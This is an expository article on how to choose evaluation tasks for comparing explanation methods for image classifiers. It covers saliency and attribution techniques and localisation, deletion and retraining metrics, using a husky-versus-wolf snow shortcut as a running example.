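# Choosing evaluation tasks for comparing explanation methods for image classifiers

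## Explanation methods, evaluation tasks and the question a comparison asks

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label and a score for each possible label. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks. Training adjusts a network's millions of numerical weights until its labels fit a large set of examples. No engineer writes the rule the network uses to tell a husky from a wolf, and nobody can simply read that rule off the weights. An explanation method is a procedure that gives a human-readable account of what the classifier responds to, for one picture or in general. Many methods produce a heatmap, a copy of the picture in which bright areas mark the pixels that mattered. Others synthesise a new picture, or return a number for a concept such as "stripes".

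Two methods often give different explanations of the same classifier, so researchers compare them. A comparison needs an evaluation task, which consists of labeled images, a trained classifier, a reference answer (whatever the comparison counts as a correct explanation) and a score. The choice of task can decide which method ranks highest, or whether any does, so a published ranking means little to a reader who does not know what its task measured.

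### What the methods compute

An attribution method, or saliency method, gives every pixel or region of one picture a score for its importance to one prediction. The simplest such score is a gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a linear classifier, where the class score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given picture $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$:

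$$M = \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} \right|_{I_0}$$

A pixel gets a high value if a tiny change to it would move the score a lot.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which produces sharper images by altering the backward pass, the computation that carries derivatives from the output back to the pixels. The networks contain units called ReLUs, which let positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the returning signal at every unit whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. The result is no longer a true gradient, so a bright pixel doesn't necessarily mean that a tiny change there would move the score.

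Plain gradients have a different weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. It climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ made all the difference. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$ (for photographs, usually a black image), moves in a straight line to the real picture $x$, and adds up the gradients of the network's output $F$ on the way:

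$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores of all the pixels sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that goes by the name of completeness.

SmoothGrad attacks the speckle in gradient maps by averaging. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the picture $n$ times, compute a gradient map for each copy, and take the mean:

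$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{M(x + \epsilon_1) + M(x + \epsilon_2) + \dots + M(x + \epsilon_n)}{n}$$

Here $M$ is the gradient map and each $\epsilon$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. They found little visible change beyond 50 copies.

Grad-CAM works further inside the network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each of which records roughly where in the picture some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions of each grid to get a weight, and then add up the weighted grids:

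$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

The map is only 14 by 14 cells for the networks of that time, and software stretches it to the size of the picture.

Occlusion needs no gradients at all. One covers part of the picture, runs the classifier again and notes how far the score falls; Zeiler and Fergus used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). LIME is a more elaborate relative. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the picture into patches of similar pixels (superpixels), grey out random selections of them, and record the output of the classifier $f$ each time. They then look for a simple model $g$ that predicts those outputs from the presence or absence of each patch:

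$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how poorly $g$ approximates $f$, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to variants close to the original picture, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. When $g$ is linear, its weights on the patches are the explanation.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory to score the features of an image. The calculation adds features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the model's output. A feature's final score is its average credit over all possible orders. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the scores as dividing the difference between the prediction and the average prediction among the features. Because $n$ features have $n!$ possible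 orders, practical versions approximate the scores.

Feature visualisation does not start from a photograph to be explained. Simonyan and colleagues, in the same paper that gave the gradient map, search for the image that the network scores highest for a class, with a penalty that keeps pixel values small:

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

Other versions target a single unit of the network, or pick strongly activating pictures out of a collection.

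A concept score lets the user choose which question to ask about a network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes a method called TCAV, in which the user gathers example pictures of a concept, such as snowy scenes, after the network has been trained. A linear classifier then finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates those examples from other pictures. The concept score is the share of a class's pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for the class.

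### Why nobody can simply mark a heatmap

People use heatmaps because they do not know what the classifier relies on, so they also cannot tell whether a heatmap is correct. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth and judged maps by eye. They inspected a random sample of 200 pictures to see whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. In pictures with two objects, they checked whether the map for one avoided the other, for example whether the map for "monkey" avoided the spoon. They also noted that scattered bright pixels may be noise or may accurately show that the network depends on scattered pixels.

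Numerical scores have the same problem. One test alters the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how far the class score drops. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data, and that the class score may drop for that reason alone. Another test measures how much of the heatmap falls inside a box around the object. A map that highlights the leaf under a butterfly scores lower on this test even if the network did use the leaf. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could distinguish between errors caused by the altered data, the model and the explanation method, so they turned to axioms instead.

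Explanation methods can disagree even when no information is hidden, because "importance" has more than one reasonable meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero for both variables and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assign all of the rise to $x_1$, the smaller variable, which determines the output. The Shapley calculation gives each variable half, because the output rises only when the second variable is changed from its baseline, and each variable comes second in half of the possible orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective". Anyone who designs an evaluation task has to choose a meaning of importance, and often does so without noticing.

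### The parts of a task, with huskies and wolves

A classifier built by Ribeiro and colleagues makes a good running example because its fault was deliberate. They wanted to see whether people would spot the fault once they had explanations. They hand-picked 20 training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) learned to separate the two using features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. It classified 60 other pictures as "Wolf" if they had snow or a light background at the bottom, and as "Husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. Snow here is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means.

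To turn this into a task for comparing heatmaps, a designer needs a reference answer and a score. The obvious reference answer is the snow, which someone outlines by hand in each test picture. The score is the share of the heatmap's total brightness that falls inside the outline.

Changing one part of the comparison can change the result or what it means. If method X puts 80 per cent of its brightness on the snow and 20 per cent on the animal, and method Y does the reverse, X scores 0.8 and Y scores 0.2 against the snow outline. Against a box around the animal, the scores swap, although the maps are the same. If the classifier is replaced with one that was also trained on many huskies in snow, snow may no longer be the right answer, even for the same photographs. And if snow fills three quarters of each picture, an evenly grey map computed without the classifier scores 0.75 against the snow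 outline, just below X's 0.8.

The colour of the shortcut can also affect the comparison. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's summed gradient by the pixel's distance from a baseline. If the baseline is black, white snow is at the maximum distance, while a black collar would receive almost no attribution, however heavily the classifier relied on it. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which such a map will never highlight. A task that uses snow as the shortcut could therefore give integrated gradients an advantage that it would lose with a dark shortcut.

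The reference answer is also uncertain, because the classifier responds to snow or a light background at the bottom, so its real cue may be brightness low in the frame. If so, a heatmap that marks only the lower snow describes the classifier better than one that marks all the snow, but a score that rewards covering the whole outline would rank the first heatmap lower.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

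*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language systems, distinguishes two qualities that evaluations often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which for a heatmap depends mostly on whether it highlights what they expect the model to use. A third quality, usefulness, is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a specified task.

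Suppose a classifier labels a husky "Wolf" because of the snow in the picture, and a heatmap highlights the snow under its paws. The heatmap is faithful, but it is implausible to a person who assumes that the network relies on the animal, and it fails a test of whether highlights fall on the object. It is very useful to an engineer who must decide whether to release the classifier, and useless to a student who wants to learn how huskies differ from wolves. A second heatmap that highlights the ears and muzzle is plausible but unfaithful. For the engineer it is worse than no heatmap, because it makes a bad prediction look well founded. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that this combination may be the worst case. A third heatmap could mark exactly the pixels that drive the score, but in a speckle too fine for people to recognize as snow. It would do well on a test that deletes pixels without being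 useful to anyone.

Praise for a method often concerns only one of these qualities. For example, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad's maps as more aligned with human expectations than plain gradient maps. This is a claim about plausibility, and as the snow classifier shows, it implies little about faithfulness.

Most comparisons are meant to measure faithfulness, which is also the hardest quality to measure. Researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still lists faithfulness as an open problem. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness until someone has solved that problem. This seems too strict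 for classifiers like the snow detector, whose builders know a good deal about what drives the output and can test the rest. But marking the correct region doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that attribution methods may mark the right structure because it stands out visually, and would have marked it even if it carried no information. They might mark bright snow behind a dark animal for this reason.

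### Three levels of evaluation

How much of this a test can settle depends on whether it involves people and, if so, which people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels.

At the top are "application-grounded" tests, in which domain experts do their real job with the help of explanations. For the snow classifier, the experts might be park staff who count wolves in images from automatic cameras, and the measure would be how many wrong labels they catch. These tests give direct evidence of whether explanations help people do the job. But they take up the time of scarce experts and need careful design, including a baseline that shows how well explanations written by humans would help. A missing baseline can ruin a test. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, cites a well-known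 study in which five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen better when given a model's predictions with explanations. The study had no condition with the predictions alone, so nobody can tell what the explanations contributed.

"Human-grounded" tests still use people but simplify the task. Lay participants can choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or state what would have to change for the output to change. They are cheaper and more numerous than experts, and the designer can control the task's difficulty. Choosing between two heatmaps mostly measures plausibility, however, while predicting the output requires some understanding of the model.

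Tests at the third level use a formal stand-in for quality instead of people. Ribeiro and colleagues ran one such "functionally-grounded" test on text classifiers that could use at most ten features for any input, so the right features were known. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of them. A test of this kind costs little and anyone can repeat it, but its value depends entirely on the stand-in. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the class of method, or when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. They leave open which stand-ins predict success in which applications. Someone would have to test, for example, whether the share of brightness on the snow predicts how many errors the park staff catch.

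### Writing down the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that the evaluation match the claim, so the first step in any design is to write down the claim that the comparison is meant to support or refute. It needs to be as specific as "People who see ten Grad-CAM maps name snow as the cue more often than people who see ten LIME maps", rather than "Grad-CAM is better than LIME". Writing such a specific claim requires several decisions.

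An explanation can make a claim about a single picture or about the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues say that LIME describes how the classifier behaves near one picture, and that a feature that matters there may not matter overall. A heatmap can therefore be correct for one picture of a husky without showing the general rule the classifier uses.

Another question is whether the user needs to know where the evidence is or what it is. A heatmap with a bright patch over the snow shows where the evidence is, but not whether the classifier responds to whiteness, texture or light at the bottom of the frame. Some cues have no location. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that no selection of superpixels can explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Every heatmap method would fail a task built on such a cue, and that result would be meaningful only if users need to find cues of that kind.

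The designer must also decide whether the claim is about the model or about the data. The link between snow and wolves in those 20 pictures is a fact about the data, and using reference answers drawn from the data alone assumes that the classifier learned it. Chaszczewicz reports a related problem that Faber and colleagues described for networks that classify graphs. A model can output class 0 by default and switch to class 1 only when it finds positive evidence. Nothing in a class 0 input then drives the prediction, so an explanation method has no evidence to find. The snow classifier may well be of this type, since it answers "Husky" when there is no snow. If so, using an outline of the dog as the reference answer for a correct "Husky" prediction would penalise every faithful method. The sensible course is to restrict the claim to "Wolf" predictions or to specify what the heatmap should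 show when the cue is the absence of something.

A comparison also needs to define importance, because small differences in the definition can change how large a method's advantage appears. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) compares a new method, Reveal-IG, with integrated gradients and several relatives. It ranks pixels both by the absolute value of their scores and by positive evidence for the class only. Reveal-IG's largest gains come from evaluations that use the sign, and the gap narrows when the ranking ignores it. Neither ranking is wrong, but they support different claims.

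The last factor is the user's job, including the time and knowledge the user has for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a clinician at a patient's bedside, who must understand an explanation in moments, with a scientist who can spend days on one model. Evidence that a method works best for the clinician does not establish that it also works best for the scientist.

Judging explanations by the job they help a person do also makes it possible to compare different kinds. A designer can lay a heatmap over an outline of the snow and count pixels, but a synthesised "wolf" image has no pixels in that photograph to count, so no reference answer works for both. As Selvaraju and colleagues note, such images depict the model overall and not its prediction for a particular input. It would also be unfair to ask participants why the classifier mislabelled one particular husky, since only the heatmap deals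 with that husky. But both kinds of explanation could help a person predict the classifier's answers for twenty new photographs, or name the cue it relies on. The heatmaps could do this by highlighting snow in several pictures, and the synthesised image by showing something white and textureless. The heatmap group should therefore see several well-chosen pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues' procedure selects a small set whose explanations together cover the important features with little repetition.

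Concept scores suit tasks that supply a list of candidate cues, because someone must already suspect a cue, such as snow, and collect examples of it before it can be scored. They are poorly suited to open questions such as "what does this classifier go by?" Whichever task the designer picks, the comparison measures how useful the explanations are to people. If people do better with heatmaps than with synthesised images, the synthesised images may still be just as faithful but harder to read.

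### Whether any method can be validated apart from a use

Because so much depends on the claim and the job, a general verdict on a method may not be possible. Chaszczewicz argues that it is not, citing the histories of saliency maps for images, attention weights for text, and explainers for graph networks. In each, researchers proposed a method and demonstrated it in a simple setting, later tests cast doubt on it, and further tests contradicted one another, leaving it unclear which variant suits which purpose. For images, the doubts came from "sanity checks" in which several methods gave much the same map for a trained network and a randomised one, and researchers then disputed what those checks prove. Tests with known answers do not solve the problem in Chaszczewicz's view, because their results need not carry over to real pictures. Even a perfect metric would not be enough, since people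 draw their own conclusions from the map.

For the theoretical part of the argument, Chaszczewicz cites a result by Bilodeau and colleagues that with any attribution method satisfying completeness and linearity, users cannot in general do better than random guessing at tasks such as identifying spurious features. The result applies to finding the snow, and it covers integrated gradients and SHAP, which have the strongest mathematical justification of the methods above. Chaszczewicz concludes that explanations without guarantees relevant to the task are themselves black boxes, and proposes either deriving guarantees from the requirements of a specific task or developing a method for one use and testing it there.

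Chaszczewicz says that nobody evaluated the early saliency methods quantitatively, but Selvaraju and colleagues reported a localisation error of 56.5 per cent for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, against 61.1 for gradient maps. (That figure measures how well a box drawn from the map fits the object, not how faithful the map is.) The impossibility result holds "in general", so success on particular kinds of model remains possible. Chaszczewicz also cites as evidence two studies that had conflicting results, although both gave the same group of experts the same job of spotting fraudulent card payments. Jesus and colleagues found that explanations helped, while Amarasinghe and colleagues, with a slightly different set-up, found no significant difference. If tests tied to a single use can disagree, tying a test to a use does not by itself make it reliable.

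General-purpose tests are useful partly because no one can test every method on every application, as Chaszczewicz acknowledges. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who insist on real applications, still expect researchers to validate core methods on a variety of synthetic and standard benchmarks. Some questions also concern no particular group of users, so an experiment with park staff, for example, would be a poor way to answer them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained networks, using the same 1,000 pictures and five metrics throughout, to test whether a method's behaviour carries over from convolutional networks to vision transformers, the newer family of image networks.

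The better reason is that some failures matter for every use that depends on the model. Sundararajan and colleagues require a score of zero for any variable that has no effect on the network's output. A method that breaks this rule badly will mislead both the engineer and the park staff, and an evaluator can establish the failure without consulting either. A general test can therefore give good grounds for dropping a method from a comparison, but passing it gives much weaker grounds for recommending the method for a particular job. Integrated gradients, for example, obey the rule and still fall under the impossibility result.

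Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a way to combine the two approaches. Their proposed table would have a row for each real job and a column for each method, and each cell would hold the method's measured performance at that job. Designers could look for patterns in the table to find which jobs are similar, then use the results from similar jobs when they face a new one. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect the table to be expensive because every cell requires an experiment in a real application, so they suggest first using cheaper, simulated tasks to test guesses about which jobs are similar.

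## Tasks on ordinary photographs

The easiest evaluation tasks to set up use existing photographs and an already trained classifier. Nobody knows what such a classifier relies on, so the designer needs another source for the reference answer. One option is to ask people to mark the part of each picture that ought to matter. Another is to remove parts of the picture, run the classifier again and treat the change in its output as the answer.

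### Comparing a heatmap with a marked region

The pointing game comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which tested how well heatmaps find a named object in a crowded scene. One takes the brightest point of the heatmap and checks whether it lies inside the region that people marked for the object. For $N$ pictures with heatmaps $E_i$ and marked regions $A_i$, the score is the share of hits:

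$$\mathrm{PG} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_p E_i(p) \in A_i\big]$$

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) calculates this share for each object category and then averages over the categories. The game needs almost no processing of the heatmap, so it is easy to apply to methods whose maps look very different. But it scores only the map's brightest point, so a map that peaks on a dog's nose counts as a hit even if the rest of its brightness is on the sofa.

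Intersection over union (IoU) takes in the whole map. The designer picks a threshold and turns the heatmap into a black-and-white mask $B_i$ of the pixels above it. For each picture, the score divides the area that the mask and the marked region share by the area that they cover together, and a benchmark reports the average over all its pictures:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_i = \frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{|A_i \cup B_i|}$$

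The IoU depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose a picture has 100 cells and the animal fills 30 of them. A strict threshold keeps the five brightest cells, all on the animal, for an IoU of 5/30, or 0.17. A looser one keeps 20 cells, 15 of them on the animal, for 15/35, or 0.43. A very loose one keeps 60 cells, including the whole animal, for 30/60, or 0.50. All three masks come from the same heatmap, but the least precise one scores highest. A mask of the entire picture would score 0.30 without any heatmap.

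*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembles eight datasets for scores of this kind. In five of them, the classifier has to tell men from women, natural scenes from urban ones, or scans with lung nodules, pancreatic tumours or prohibited luggage from scans without them. People marked the reference regions for these five, and a region in the lung scans counts only if at least half of the radiologists who annotated it agreed. The other three datasets cover pet breeds, actions and everyday objects, and use the outline of the foreground in place of a human explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained two networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on each dataset and compared six attribution methods. One was RISE, introduced by Petsiuk and colleagues, which covers random parts of a picture many times and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score that the uncovered parts produce.

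These are the results for ResNet-18 on the dataset of men and women. The last column is insertion, a removal score for which higher is also better.

| Method | IoU | Pointing game | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.130 | 0.308 | 0.688 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.142 | 0.291 | 0.663 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.344 | 0.214 | 0.363 |
| Input × gradient | 0.340 | 0.291 | 0.401 |
| Occlusion | 0.130 | 0.262 | 0.679 |
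| RISE | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.845 |

Integrated gradients ranks first on IoU, by a very small margin, and last on the other two scores. IoU and the pointing game use the same human outlines, so the disagreement between them comes entirely from how each score is calculated from the map. The ranking of the methods also changes between the eight datasets.

A plain outline treats every pixel of a cat as equally important, which is not how people recognise cats. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked ten people per picture to draw around the areas that best explained the label, and merged the ten answers into a graded mask. With living things, people often chose the face. The collection covers 1,000 pictures from PASCAL VOC and 100 from ImageNet, two standard photograph collections. Because the mask has shades of grey, like the heatmap,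 the comparison needs no threshold. The score is one minus the average difference over the $P$ pixels:

$$1 - \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} |E(p) - A(p)|$$

Mohseni and colleagues tested whether the extra work of making graded masks changes the scores. On 100 pictures of cats and dogs with Grad-CAM maps, scores from graded masks correlated at 0.90 with scores from plain outlines, so an outline would have been enough in most cases. They also had 200 participants rate how well the maps explained the object. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the graded-mask scores and at 0.27 with the outline scores, so graded masks predict people's approval better, though still weakly. Part of the mismatch between ratings and scores comes from the raters, who gave lower marks to LIME's blocky patches than to Grad-CAM's smooth blobs and were more forgiving of highlighted background than of missed parts of the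 animal.

Unlike these two benchmarks, a comparison on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, shows how high a score one could reasonably hope for. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding in the test pictures, and these outlines served as the reference answer. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, and the researchers scored their outlines in the same way as the heatmaps. The best combination of method and network tested was generally Grad-CAM with DenseNet121. On average its IoU was 24 per cent below the radiologists' and its hit rate in the pointing game 29 per cent below. The gap varied widely between findings. For lung lesions the heatmaps' IoU was 76 per cent lower, while for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter) it was more than double the radiologists'. The radiologists' highest IoU for any finding was 0.72, for enlarged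 hearts, so a score near 1 was not a realistic target.

The heatmaps did worst on small findings and on long or irregular ones. The researchers suspect the cause is Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which has to cover an X-ray some 2,000 pixels wide. They smoothed the speckled integrated gradients maps before computing IoU, and chose the amount of smoothing on separate images. This is sensible, but the score then reflects both the method and the smoothing.

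### When the evidence lies outside the region

All of these scores rely on the assumption that the classifier uses the region that people marked. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, a heatmap that highlights the road is correct, but it scores lower when compared with a box around the car. The snow classifier is the extreme case, since its most faithful heatmap barely overlaps the animal.

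A low score is therefore ambiguous. If a heatmap misses a tumour, the classifier may have used the tumour and the method misreported it, or the classifier may have used something else in the scan and the method reported that correctly. Both may also have gone wrong. For this reason, the X-ray researchers cannot say whether the networks or the heatmaps were at fault in their own results. Their classifier was very good at detecting support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, but the brightest point of its heatmap fell on the device in only 36 per cent of cases. The classifier's accuracy does not show that the heatmap was wrong, because the classifier may have relied on evidence outside the marked region.

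*Saliency-Bench* probably contains an example. Its pancreas scans with tumours come from one collection and its healthy scans from another, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge could introduce a bias. A network could learn to tell the two sources apart by contrast or image noise without using the tumour. With ResNet-18, the six methods score between 0.06 and 0.12 IoU on this dataset. They may all be poor at finding small tumours, or some may be accurately explaining a network that ignores the tumours.

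Graded human masks have the same problem. Mohseni and colleagues trim each mask to the object's exact outline to remove drawing errors, so no background pixel can count as correct. They also state that their benchmark does not measure fidelity to the model, and that they assume the explanations are already faithful.

Such tasks are reasonable when the user needs a map that agrees with people, as is sometimes the case. Many vendors of chest X-ray software use heatmaps to show a doctor where the suspected disease is. The doctor wants to find the lesion, not learn how the network works, so a map that faithfully highlights a smudge at the edge of the film is useless. IoU against a radiologist's outline is a fair test of the network and the explanation method as a single product. A designer who wants to know which maps users will accept can also reasonably measure plausibility, provided that the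 write-up doesn't call it faithfulness. When independent evidence shows that the classifier relies on the object, plausibility and faithfulness nearly coincide. Grid and mosaic versions of the pointing game, which combine several photographs into one picture, are designed to create this situation.

### Deletion and insertion

A task can credit a heatmap for highlighting the road or the snow only if the reference answer comes from the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores for this, deletion and insertion, which build on earlier tests that removed pixels in order of importance.

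Deletion starts from the intact picture. One replaces the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest with a neutral colour, a small batch at a time, and records the class probability after each batch. If the heatmap found the pixels that matter, the probability falls fast. With $x_k$ for the picture after $k$ of $L$ steps and $f_c$ for the output for class $c$, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, write the score as an average:

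$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} f_c(x_k)$$

This is close to the area under the curve, and lower is better. Insertion runs the other way. It starts from an empty or blurred canvas and puts the highest-ranked pixels back first. With $x(r)$ for the canvas after a share $r$ of the pixels has returned, the score is again an area, and higher is better:

$$\mathrm{Ins} = \int_0^1 f_c(x(r))\, dr$$

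Suppose the snow classifier labels a husky "Wolf" with probability 0.90 in a picture that is 40 per cent snow. Method X ranks the snow pixels first, and Method Y reverses the whole ranking, so the snow comes last. The probabilities here are invented.

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
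| Method Y | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.67 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives X an area of $0.2 \times (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.025) = 0.215$. X wins clearly, although a test using a box around the husky would have ranked it last. The insertion scores can be worked out from the deletion curves because, as Gevaert and colleagues note, inserting the most important pixels leaves the same picture as deleting all the others. If both tests use the same neutral colour, X's insertion curve is Y's deletion curve read from right to left, and its area is 0.67.

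The neutral colour is hard to choose. White would be a bad choice for this classifier because deleted parts of the husky would look like snow. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a similar problem with insertion. If the first pixels added to a plain canvas happen to form an oval, the classifier may classify the image as a balloon. They therefore insert pixels into a blurred copy of the picture, which has no such sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour instead of blur, because a good classifier can infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. These settings affect the scores, sometimes heavily.

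The two scores also favor different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that a deletion curve falls fastest when the map sharply picks out a few decisive spots. An insertion curve starts from almost nothing, so it benefits from a more spread-out map that brings in useful secondary detail along with the main evidence. When the paper's method drew its maps on a finer grid for the same classifier, its deletion score improved slightly, from 0.097 to 0.090, but its insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper gives the same explanation for RISE's strong insertion results, and RISE does have the highest insertion score in the *Saliency-Bench* table above.

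Both scores also face Sundararajan and colleagues' objection that the output may drop only because a damaged picture is unfamiliar. Gevaert and colleagues limit the damage by removing at most 15 per cent of the pixels, as in the original version of the test. They add that nobody knows exactly how much the problem distorts the scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion to insertion for a similar reason, since deletion's early steps stay close to the real photograph.

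### Remove and retrain

A classifier that has never seen damaged pictures can be trained on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test as ROAR, or "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, the test ranks the pixels of every picture in the dataset and removes, say, the top 30 per cent. It then trains a new network on the damaged pictures and measures its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the method found the informative pixels. The paper repeats the training five times for every method and every level of removal to average out chance. Comparing six methods at five levels therefore takes 150 training runs, so later users often use small pictures.

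The test does correct the fault it was designed to address. On artificial data where only some features carried information, the paper reports that accuracy stayed level until removal reached those features, at 75 per cent, as it should. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. It found that removing almost 70 per cent of the pixels, starting with those ranked highest by integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP), did not reduce the retrained network's accuracy.

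But those maps could still be correct about the original network. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because a retrained network can use other parts of the picture. In their view, the test measures how informative pixels are in the data, whereas attribution methods are meant to describe one particular model. Suppose a perfect heatmap for the snow classifier marks all the snow, and ROAR removes it from every picture. The new network has to learn the animals' faces, and if it succeeds, accuracy barely falls. The ROAR score would then imply that snow was unimportant, although the original classifier used hardly anything else. The 2018 paper itself notes that when features are redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them have been removed.

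*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), which used ROAR, pointed out that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If the heatmap marks the snow precisely, removing those pixels leaves a grey area in the shape of the snow. The network can still use that shape to predict "Wolf", so accuracy stays high because the heatmap was so precise.

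Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a fault that one can demonstrate without knowing what the network uses. Take a heatmap $E$ of a model $f$ and apply some fixed processing $T$, such as a blur, that makes no use of the model or the data. By a basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, the result cannot contain more information about the model than the original map did:

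$$I(f; T(E)) \le I(f; E)$$

If ROAR measured information about the model, blurring a map should never improve its score. Song and colleagues found that it often does. Blurrier maps tended to score better on three datasets, and the same pattern appeared in ROAD, a variant of the test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* independently reports a similar result. Its own method scored slightly below Grad-CAM, and smoothing closed the gap. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided blur in deletion for a reason that plausibly applies here too. A network can fill small scattered gaps from the pixels around them, but not one large gap, so a method that highlights blobs removes more information than one that highlights scattered pixels. A better ROAR score for Grad-CAM than for integrated gradients is therefore weak evidence about either method.

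### One missing patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, keep the idea of training on damaged pictures but make the damage small and random. Their in-domain single-deletion score, or IDSDS, works like this. First they paint over one randomly chosen patch in half of the ImageNet training pictures, using the collection's average colour, a mid grey, and continue the network's training on the result. The other half stay intact, so that both kinds of picture are familiar to the network. They then cut each test picture $x_n$ into $P$ patches, delete one patch at a time, and note how far the output for the correct class drops. They also add up the heatmap's values inside each patch. The score is the Spearman correlation $r$, which compares two rankings, between the drops and the sums, averaged over all $N$ pictures:

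$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big( \big\langle A(x_n)_{p_m} \big\rangle_{m=1}^{P},\ \big\langle f(x_n) - f(x_n^{p_m}) \big\rangle_{m=1}^{P} \Big)$$

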